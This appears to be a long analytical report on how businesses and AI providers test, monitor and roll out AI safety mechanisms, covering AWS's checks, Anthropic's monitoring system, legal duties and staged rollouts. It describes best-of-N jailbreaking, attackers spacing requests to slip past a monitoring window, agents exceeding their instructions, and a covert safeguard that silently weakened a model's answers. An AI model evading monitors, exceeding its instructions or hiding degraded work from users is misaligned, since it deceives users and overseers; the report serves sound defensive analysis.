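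Mistakes in step 2 are worse because they affect every later answer. "Within 60 days" could mean 60 days from the storm or from the day the customer noticed the damage. If the model picks the wrong starting point and the staff miss it, the check will consistently approve wrong answers and reject right ones.

When AWS made the checks generally available, it added support for documents of up to 80,000 tokens, tests that customers can save and rerun, automatically generated scenarios, and a setting for how closely several language models' translations of the same text must agree. Requiring agreement catches some random errors, but the models may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

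AWS claims that the finished product "identifies correct model responses with up to 99% accuracy". Even without "up to", the claim could mean at least three things. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong.

| What 99% might measure | What happens | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers that the check approves | It approves 891 of the 900 right answers | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |
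| Share of approved answers that are right | If it approves 500 answers, 495 of them are right | 5 |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | It makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts | Up to 10 |

AWS's wording fits the first meaning best, which is the least useful for a company worried about wrong answers. The second would be more reassuring, but the check might achieve it by approving very little. In the example, it fails to approve 405 right answers, and the insurer has to decide whether to show them, rewrite them or send them to a person. The figure also depends on whether AWS counted the answers for which the check reached no verdict. AWS doesn't publish the test data or the method with the figure, so a buyer can't tell which meaning is right.

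The insurer can measure the check's miss rate on its own policy more easily than AWS can, because it knows the policy and the questions its staff ask. It could write 300 wrong answers of the kinds that worry it most and save them as tests. If the check approves none of them, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate under 1% for those kinds of answer. General availability made these tests easier to repeat, which is probably more useful to the insurer than the 99% figure.

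### Why Anthropic changed its rule on stored data

Anthropic released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a monitoring system, in beta to some of the customers with the most sensitive data. It built EFS because many such customers would not accept its original monitoring rule.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days on every platform. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each exchange and then discards it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as its main example of an attack that needs stored data to detect. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look like an ordinary odd request on its own, but the attack becomes clear when they are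 viewed together.

Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and every access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes Anthropic as writing in a report that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

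To use Fable 5 on Bedrock at launch, customers had to run a command that let AWS share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ reported complaints that AWS had given security teams no advance notice and had put the instructions for blocking the setting across a whole organisation in a subsection of its documentation. Bedrock also recorded changes to the setting under a different name from its usual events, so a company's existing alarms would not go off if an employee switched on data sharing. AWS has since published advice on keeping Fable 5 in separate projects.

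An insurer still has to set retention separately for each AWS region, so a choice made in Frankfurt has no effect in Ireland. If the insurer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the data wherever it processed the request, which may break a promise to keep customers' data in one country. If the insurer forbids storage throughout its organisation, it loses access to Fable 5 unless AWS has approved it for zero retention.

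Banks and other regulated companies generally accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the model. Letting Anthropic hold their data meant notifying customers, rewriting contracts and satisfying internal storage rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that they objected to who did the review rather than to the review itself. Only certain people may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and these companies already employed staff with that clearance.

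Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers and announced it on 1 September. Eight members of a risk group for large US financial institutions helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when a person could look. These were large companies that had chosen to take part, so their approval is good evidence that the design suits big banks but weaker evidence that it suits small insurers with no security team.

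Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 until EFS was ready. They could use the model for months without the stored data that Anthropic had said it needed to detect the most sophisticated misuse. The other safeguards still applied, and these customers were probably low-risk, but Anthropic in effect suspended a safety mechanism because important customers found it unacceptable.

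### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The public beta opened on 23 November 2026. For a customer that joins, monitoring works like this:

1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the record of who opened what.
2. After each exchange, the provider moves the prompt and the answer to that storage and deletes its temporary copy.
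3. Automated systems scan the stored records for patterns across many requests, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. They also look for AI agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.
4. When the monitoring finds a possible problem, it creates an alert for the customer.
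5. The customer's security staff investigate and report the outcome to Anthropic.

Anthropic calls the alert a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured arguments of the same name that developers prepare before a release. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations. It doesn't contain the prompts or the answers. Anthropic gets an alert too, but Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the company can't open the related data.

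Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report based partly on Anthropic's documentation, says the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's own team can't read directly. The records may also include the model's reasoning. If the team can't read the records, an investigator may have to use the identification numbers to find the same conversations in the company's ordinary logs. On Bedrock, an insurer should therefore turn on logging before it joins EFS.

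Turow described "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, which leaves open how often they run. Anthropic also refers to a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length, and Help Net Security pointed out that the length affects what an attacker could hide by spacing requests apart. If an attacker takes one step of an operation each week for 12 weeks, a 30-day window contains at most five of the steps at any time, and a five-day window at most one. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the length secret, but without it customers can't judge how much protection they have against patient attackers.

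The monitoring also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the main way software connects to Claude. Exame reports that EFS doesn't automatically cover files that customers upload separately, the results of batch jobs or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. The last gap deserves customers' attention because managed agents can act for long periods with little supervision.

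Anthropic's announcement gives neither a miss rate nor a false positive rate for the monitoring. If the insurer's staff have 20,000 conversations a day and the scans wrongly flag 0.05% of them, there will be ten false alerts a day. At half an hour each, they take five hours, or most of one employee's working day. If real misuse occurs once a month, the employee will read about 300 false alerts for every true one, and may well start closing them without much thought. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS and expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", so for many customers the main expense will be the staff time spent on alerts.

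Under EFS, nobody may use the stored data to train models or classifiers. This helps confidentiality but makes the monitoring harder to improve, because Anthropic has to rely on what its customers' security teams choose to report.

OpenAI has been testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that customers could either store the data themselves or leave it with OpenAI under keys they control. OpenAI would receive a narrow warning signal but not the text that triggered it. If both companies succeed, a business will be able to choose either one and keep both confidentiality and monitoring across conversations, but it will still need error rates to compare the two systems.

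### Who is responsible under each arrangement

Which company runs the scans depends on where the customer uses Claude. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. On the platforms where Anthropic runs the service, Anthropic handles the data on the customer's behalf, according to its *API and data retention*. The beta doesn't yet support Microsoft Foundry.

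| Arrangement for Fable 5 | Who stores the data | Who runs the monitoring | Who investigates an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, without EFS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Bedrock, with EFS | Customer | AWS | Customer |
| Google-managed Claude, with EFS | Customer | Google | Customer |
| Anthropic's own platform, without EFS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own platform, with EFS | Customer | Anthropic | Customer |

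EFS moves storage and investigation to the customer but leaves monitoring with the provider. The provider's system has failed if the scans miss an attack, but the customer has failed if the scans detect one and nobody reads the alert. The customer will find that hard to explain to a regulator because the alert is in its own storage.

On Bedrock, Anthropic designed the detection, AWS operates it, and the insurer configured the storage, so the insurer can't easily tell which of the three caused a miss. An insurer should therefore ask AWS how it would learn that the scans had stopped. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months on the contractor platforms, which shows that a safety mechanism can be inactive without anyone noticing.

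Sending alerts to the customer works best against outsiders. If a thief is using an employee's login, the insurer can cancel it within minutes and phone the employee, while Anthropic would first have to find the right person to call. It works much less well if the customer is the culprit, because the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic reduces this risk by restricting EFS to eligible organisations and receiving its own alert. But without the text, Anthropic can't tell whether a customer's report of a false positive is honest.

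In its terms for betas, AWS tells customers not to use them for sensitive data unless it says otherwise, but companies want EFS because their data is sensitive. AWS may not regard the Bedrock version as a beta, or it may make an exception. The insurer should get AWS's position in writing before sending medical claims through the system, because the cap on liability depends on it.

The temporary zero retention on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026. According to AWS, all traffic can then be stored for up to 30 days. An insurer that hasn't set up its own storage by then may have to let AWS hold the data or stop using the model.

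### Legal duties

AWS's terms make customers responsible for using its AI services lawfully, even when another company built the model. This clause divides responsibility between AWS and the insurer, but it can't remove a duty that the law places on someone else.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duty | Does a preview label matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developer | Hardly, once customers in the EU can use the model |
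| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Maker of the high-risk system and the business using it | No, once the system is in use |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force | Developer | Possibly, if customers mainly evaluate the model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developer | Possibly, for the same reason |
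| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment on AI | In force | Employer | No |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. A safety classifier is one way to reduce those risks, so a developer that uses one needs some evidence that it works. The Act sets no maximum miss rate. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and gets no grace period.

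The EU AI Act covers a model once a company supplies it in the EU in the course of business, even if the model is free or its public release is called a preview. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions.

A platform that only hosts another company's model doesn't take on the duties of the model's developer, and neither does a customer that puts a filter in front of it. Either could take on those duties by retraining the model, though few customers will retrain it enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally counts as its developer if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

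The high-risk rules come closer to requiring real validation. They apply to AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, deciding who gets credit, and assessing risks or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The maker must ensure the system is suitably robust and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The business using the system must follow those instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign trained people to oversee it. A platform that supplies a component, such as a filter, must agree in writing to give the maker the information it needs.

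The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only answers staff's questions about storm claims would probably fall outside the rules. If the insurer used the same model to price health cover for individuals, it could be both the maker and the user of a high-risk system, and it would then need the error rates that AWS and Anthropic don't publish.

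California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report on a new or substantially modified model by the day they deploy it. They normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

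The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Of the California rules, this one is most likely to apply to an unproven safeguard. A developer that knew its biology classifier often failed and still told the public that the risk was under control could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that admits it hasn't measured the miss rate faces less legal risk, so the rule encourages companies to make modest claims but gives them little reason to do more testing.

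A preview label could matter more in California than in the EU, because California's law doesn't count giving a model to others as deployment if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. A trial with a few expert testers would fit that description, but a preview open to thousands of businesses that use the model for ordinary work probably would not, whatever the developer calls it.

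New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers but requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Neither state's law imposes these duties on a cloud platform merely for reselling another company's model, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models.

Illinois places the duty on the customer. Since 1 January 2026, employers there have been liable if their use of AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. They must also tell workers that they are using AI for such decisions. If the insurer screens job applications with a model and relies on a preview filter to remove bias, it is liable for any discrimination that results when the filter fails. It can't shift that liability to AWS, and under AWS's beta terms it can recover very little of the cost.

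An "as is" clause also has no effect on people who never signed the contract. New EU rules on defective products, which take effect through each member state's national law, treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective safety filter contributes to someone's injury, they may be able to claim compensation from the company that made it, and that company can't use its contract with a customer to exclude the claim. The rules protect only individuals, so the insurer's own losses would still be subject to the $3,600 cap.

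## Rolling out in stages

Once a company has settled the terms, it can switch the mechanism on for all customers at once or for a few at a time. A staged rollout takes days or weeks, during which most customers go without the new protection, but a faulty mechanism reaches fewer people before someone notices the fault.

### A protective update sent to everyone

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that large organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent Falcon's Windows users an update with new detection rules, and computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the number at 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

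CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that fed data to these rules supplied only 20 values.
2. Nobody noticed, partly because the tests and the first rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
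3. One of the July rules set a real condition for the 21st field. The program that checks new rules assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it passed the rule.
4. Falcon looked for the 21st value, read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists three reasons the company had to trust the update: a stress test in March, the automatic check, and four earlier rules of the same type that had worked in production. None of these showed what Falcon would do with a real condition in the 21st field.

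CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated detection rules as data rather than software and sent them to everyone at once. Staying behind did not reliably protect a customer, because the faulty rule could crash any Windows version of Falcon released in February or later.

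CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for manual repairs and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. Ten days after the update, about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online.

CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, known as rings. It waits after each step to collect data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance, and can restore the previous rules if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. Starting with 1% of the machines that crashed would have brought down about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes.

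A broken classifier on a cloud platform is easier to reverse because the platform can restore the old version without repairing customers' computers. But staff may still consider a change too minor to stage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was gradually rolling out a firewall change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular web-programming tool. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that sends settings everywhere at once. An outage followed, lasting about 25 minutes and affecting about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled, according to TechInformed.

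InfoQ (2026) reported that an earlier Cloudflare outage, in late 2025, also followed a settings change that took effect worldwide almost instantly. Cloudflare has since built a system that, by default, releases such changes gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback.

### The six stages

The first stage is offline testing on examples with known answers. Because the company chooses the attacks, this stage gives it the best evidence about which attacks the mechanism misses. But a test can't reveal a fault that none of its examples triggers. For example, CrowdStrike's automated tests of its new rule type used 12 cases, all with the same wildcard.

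The company then runs the old and new versions on stored requests and compares their decisions. This takes hours rather than weeks and shows how the new version treats ordinary work. The sample leaves out customers whose data the company isn't allowed to keep, such as banks with zero-retention agreements, and it can't include uses that customers haven't thought of yet.

Replay also depends on accurate labels. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Cisco uses to protect AI applications. It points out that labelling errors must be rarer than the false positives a company wants to measure. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 stored requests labelled harmless are really attacks, and a classifier catches 475 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, the company will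 count about 575 false positives when there are only about 100.

In shadow mode, the new version of the check runs on live requests without blocking any. The company can see how it handles current traffic and whether it slows down at busy times, but can't yet see how people react to a block.

Shadow mode also produces disagreements between the two versions, which are easy to mistake for errors. Either version may be right, according to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's filter for AI agents. At Uber, a stronger model judges sampled requests without access to the filter's decisions. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, along with a sample where they agree. If the two agree on 998,000 of a million requests and are both wrong about 0.1% of those, reviewing only the disagreements would miss nearly 1,000 errors.

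Next, the company can warn the user or an administrator that a request may break a rule, while still returning the answer. People who know the work can then report mistaken warnings. An insurer's claims staff, for instance, will recognise a legitimate question about arson faster than a reviewer at AWS would. Warnings are less useful when software sends the requests, because there may be nobody to read them. Warnings also help attackers learn which wording triggers the filter, so this stage suits an insurer's rule against giving legal advice much better than a classifier for biological weapons.

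In a canary release, the new version starts blocking requests in a small share of traffic while the rest stays on the old version. The company can then measure what happens after a block. Some people rephrase the request, others complain or give up, and a customer's software may stop working because nobody wrote code to handle a refusal. A beta for selected customers, such as that of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also limits the damage from a fault, but those customers may not resemble the rest. A canary gives a fairer comparison if the company picks the participants at random.

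Full enforcement exposes the mechanism to rare inputs and month-end jobs that a short canary can miss, and it gives more attackers a reason to look for a bypass. It also removes the comparison group, so the company could keep 1% of traffic on the old version for a few more weeks, unless attackers already know how to bypass that version.

Each stage needs a stopping rule that the company writes down before it sees the results. The limits below are examples for a platform whose current filter blocks 0.4% of requests.

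| Stage | What customers notice | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nothing | The new version exceeds its error limits or misses a known attack that the old one caught |
| Replay | Nothing | It wrongly blocks more than an extra 0.1% of past requests |
| Shadow mode | Nothing, unless the service slows down | Blocks would rise above 0.5%, or sharply for one language or industry |
| Warning | A notice beside the answer | Users report far more wrong warnings than shadow mode predicted |
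| Canary | Blocks for a small share of traffic | Blocks, failed tasks or complaints clearly exceed those in the comparison group |
| Full enforcement | Blocks for everyone | Any earlier limit fails, or a bypass appears that the old version would have stopped |

The replay limit applies to the share of all requests that are wrongly blocked, rather than the share of blocks that are wrong, because even a good classifier's blocks are mostly wrong when harmful requests are this rare.

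### How long a canary takes

Suppose the platform handles 10 million requests a day and wants to know whether a new classifier raises the share of blocked requests from 0.4% to 0.5%. At full scale, that would mean 10,000 more blocked requests a day. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (95% confidence) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real (80% power). With p₁ as the old rate and p₂ as the new one, each group needs

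n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × 0.00896 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 70,000 requests.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen confidence and power. A rough check gives the same answer. In 70,000 requests, the old version would block about 280 and the new one about 350. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 25 by chance, so a gap of 70 is 2.8 times the usual variation, which equals the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

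A canary with 1% of traffic receives 100,000 requests a day, so it reaches 70,000 in about 17 hours. The time depends heavily on the size of the rise.

| Blocked requests rise from 0.4% to | Requests needed in each group | Time at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | about 265,000 | 64 hours |
| 0.5% | about 70,000 | 17 hours |
| 0.6% | about 19,500 | under 5 hours |
| 0.8% | about 5,800 | under 90 minutes |

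Even if the canary collects enough data sooner, it should run for at least a full day and preferably a week, because overnight jobs and weekend users send different requests. The company should also set the end date in advance. If it checks every hour for a day and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 95% level, it will get a false alarm about one time in four when nothing has changed. It can set a separate, much higher threshold for stopping immediately.

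Shadow mode can detect the same rise with fewer requests because both versions evaluate the same ones. If the new version blocks everything the old one did plus another 0.1% of requests, about 8,000 requests are enough. The canary is therefore mainly useful for showing what happens when requests are actually blocked.

A canary provides almost no information about misses. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the canary receives about one harmful request a day. The same formula shows that detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% would require about 430 harmful requests in each group, which the canary would take well over a year to receive. Giving each version half of all traffic would cut this to about nine days, but half the customers would then depend on the new version. The company would also have to find every harmful request, including those that neither version flagged.

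The company can instead send known attacks through the canary. This shows whether the classifier works in the live system as it did in offline tests, though it doesn't cover attack methods the company hasn't thought of.

### Requests from the same customer

The formula treats every request as independent, but requests from one customer often resemble each other. An insurer might send 300 medical reports overnight, all on the same form. If one phrase on the form triggers the filter, the filter blocks all 300 and the canary's block rate for the day rises by 0.3 percentage points. That is three times the rise the company was trying to detect.

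Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups increases the sample needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests from each customer, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the filter's decisions are across one customer's requests. ρ is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

If the canary has 700 customers who each send 100 requests, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The 70,000 requests then carry as much information as about 11,800 independent ones. Running the canary longer with the same customers doesn't solve the problem, because even millions of requests from them would carry no more information than 700 ÷ 0.05 = 14,000 independent ones. The company would need more than 3,500 customers in each group.

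Assigning individual requests at random would remove most of this problem, because each customer would contribute to both groups. But the same question might fail at 10:00 and succeed at 10:05, which would confuse users. An attacker could also resend a request until it reached the weaker version. Assigning whole customers and including more of them is usually better for a safety filter.

The same problem affects tests before release. Pal and colleagues keep related conversations, near-duplicates and variations on one attack together, so they don't test the filter on examples similar to those they used to improve it. They also limit how many examples come from one source, so a single persistent attacker can't dominate the sample.

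### Frozen versions and pinning

A comparison between two versions is reliable only if neither changes while it runs. Uber's Persona Guardrail keeps agents to their intended jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice, for example. A classifier compares each request and answer with lists of what the agent may and may not do. Staff can edit the working lists, but the live filter uses a frozen copy that later edits don't affect. To change the filter, they edit a clone and put it through these steps:

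1. They test the clone on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on a sample of live traffic. It must meet preset limits on all three.
2. An independent reviewer must approve it before it can go live.
3. The approved copy runs in shadow mode.
4. It starts blocking for a limited share of traffic, and then replaces the old copy.

If the new copy performs worse, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the old one. Even small edits need these steps because their effects are hard to predict. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden behaviour to their best list of permitted behaviour, misses on their test set fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but false positives rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

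Uber reports that in production its filter wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate requests and allows under 2% of those it should stop. Many of the requests it misses may be harmless, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for a poem. The filter also rejects 2.1% of production prompts without checking them because they are too long, more than twice the reported rate of wrongly blocked requests. A company copying this design should decide whether to return an error for these prompts or let them through unchecked, and include the results in its error rates.

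Cisco never changes a version after releasing it. It installs each new version beside the old one, usually keeps one in production and another in shadow mode, and gradually moves customers to the new version. To reverse the move, it sends their requests back to the old version, which is still running. A training change to the main model can take longer to reverse. For example, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o.

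Cisco's process for a new detection model takes several days to several weeks. Before shadow mode begins, threat analysts and the model's owners compare the new model with the current one on a selected set of prompts and correct recurring errors. They decide whether to proceed based on changes in the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of requests flagged. When Cisco can't use customers' actual prompts, it uses synthetic or previously collected ones, which makes shadow mode less informative. Swanda and colleagues say production use has validated the system, but they publish no error rates for it.

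Parallel versions also let a customer pin a filter, which means it keeps using one version until it chooses to switch. An insurer's own test results would then stay valid until it switched, whereas they may not stay valid under the automatic updates to Guardrails. The pin has to cover the rules and thresholds as well as the classifier. CrowdStrike's customers could stay on an older version of Falcon, but its detection rules kept changing.

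Pinning is risky when the customer may be the attacker. If someone publishes a bypass for an old biology classifier, a malicious customer would want to stay on that version. Pinning therefore suits filters that protect the customer's own business, such as a check on claims advice. For filters that protect the public, the platform should set a short deadline for moving to a new version and apply urgent fixes to everyone.

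### When an attack is already spreading

Weeks of staging may be too slow for an urgent fix, so Cisco also uses signatures, which are rules that look for particular patterns of text. Staff can write a signature without retraining a model, and its effects are easier to predict. They run it against all of Cisco's stored prompts, inspect every change in the results, test it with the complete filter and then release it gradually. Shadow mode is optional for signatures. Signatures work well against an attack that people copy from a template, but much less well once attackers reword it.

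An emergency fix can still have a short canary. In ten minutes, 1% of traffic on the example platform is about 700 requests. The old filter would block about three of them, while a faulty rule that blocked a fifth of all requests would block about 140. At the usual rate of 100 harmful requests a day, the whole platform would receive fewer than one, on average, during the delay. It would receive more if many people were already using a published bypass, but a ten-minute delay is worth accepting to avoid a failure like CrowdStrike's.

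Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has automated most of the slower work of retraining its classifier. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the process:

1. Staff confirm that attacks of a new kind are getting through and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. This also makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the training data by sending misleading requests.
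2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples based on the new threat.
3. Software checks them and keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about.
4. Sangfor trains a new classifier on these and all the examples it kept from earlier rounds.
5. An automatic test decides whether the result is ready, needs more training or needs new examples. After two failures, staff take over.

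An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. From April to June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and the system handled 14 without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. Sangfor counts a threat as closed when the new classifier passes the automatic test, so attackers may still be getting through in those 14 cases.

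The test uses the F1 score, which combines misses and false positives:

F1 = 100 × (2 × caught) ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not fall by more than five points. The first condition alone allows many false positives. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a classifier that caught every harmful request but wrongly blocked 52 harmless ones would score 95.1 and pass, despite a false positive rate of over 10%. In the two rounds with a published full breakdown, the false positive rates were much lower, at 1.5% and 1.7%, on test sets built around the new threats.

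The limit on earlier threats has a different weakness, because Sangfor compares each version only with the one before it. Three successive updates could each lose five points and still pass, taking a score from 97 to 82. This hasn't happened in the published rounds. The score for attacks written in classical Chinese was 96.65 when Sangfor first trained against them and 96.24 five updates later.

Sangfor's researchers also tested the classifier on attacks they reproduced from three published methods. The latest version scored 94, 97 and 92, which suggests that it learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic. The researchers have released their test sets, so outsiders can run other classifiers on the same examples, but the results so far come from the team that built the classifier.

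Ming and colleagues mention a release review but describe neither shadow mode nor a canary between the automatic test and live use. A test set built around a new threat can't show how the classifier will treat ordinary customers, and each update produces a newly trained model that may behave differently in unexpected ways. On a platform with 10 million requests a day, a 17-hour canary would bring the total update time to 33–41 hours, about as long as Sangfor's fastest manual updates used to take.

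## Telling customers what the mechanism does

A customer can test a safety mechanism on its own work only if it can tell when the mechanism has acted. An insurer that wants to measure how Fable 5's classifiers treat its claims questions needs to know:

1. that the classifiers exist, and which subjects they cover
2. whether one of them acted on a given request, and what it did
3. which model wrote the answer
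4. which version of the classifier was running
5. how to contest a mistake, and whether the insurer can get an exemption.

The revised system card for Fable 5 covers most of this list. Anthropic gives a category of reason with each refusal and records any automatic fallback in the response from its programming interface (API). The card doesn't mention a classifier version number when it describes these responses. The insurer would have to infer the version from the date, which is hard when cloud platforms get an update later than Anthropic's own products, as happened in August.

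### How an unmarked fallback spoils a test

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether Fable 5 is worth paying more for than Opus 4.8, and tries both on 200 questions about medical reports. All the figures are invented. Fable would answer 90% correctly and Opus 70%, but Fable's biology classifier sends 150 of the 200 questions to Opus without telling anyone. The insurer's score for "Fable" is then

(50 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.7) ÷ 200 = 75%.

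The insurer sees a gain of only five points and buys the cheaper model. If each answer had carried the name of the model that wrote it, the insurer would have found that Fable was right on 45 of the 50 questions it answered. That figure would be too high if the questions the classifier let through were easier than the rest. But the insurer would at least know that the classifier was the problem, and could ask for an exemption or wait for a better version.

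Now suppose the developer cuts these fallbacks by 85%, so that only about 22 questions go to Opus. The score rises to about 88%, although neither model has changed. If the insurer had rewritten its instructions to the assistant that week, it would probably attribute the rise to the new instructions.

Anthropic's own tests show the same effect. On tasks such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus because its classifiers redirect those tasks to Opus. Anthropic knew the reason, but a customer with only the scores would have concluded that Fable was weak at cybersecurity.

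Even with full notice, a customer's test results may apply to only one account. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is working to reduce false positives, partly by considering "account trust signals". A question that passes when sent from the insurer's long-standing account might therefore trigger a fallback when sent from a new one, so the insurer should run its tests from the account it will use in production.

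### The hidden Fable 5 safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 notified users when its cybersecurity and biology classifiers acted, but not when another safeguard did. That safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised AI chips. Understanding AI noted that the passage describing it was on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

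According to that passage, the safeguard would be "not visible to the user", and Fable would go on answering, only less well. Anthropic named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are adjustments to the numbers inside the model while it works, which push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected values that alter the model's behaviour.

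With all three, Fable still writes the answer, so a log that recorded only the model's name would have been accurate but would not have shown the customer that anything had happened.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a platform with 10 million requests a day, that is about 3,000 weakened answers. Most customers would see little or no effect, but the few affected could get weakened answers to a large share of their requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of all requests, so the share would be roughly 30% or more. If they sent ten times the average, it would be about 3%.

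Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could help other developers build equally powerful systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule.

The reaction began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from several well-known people in AI:

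- Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power.
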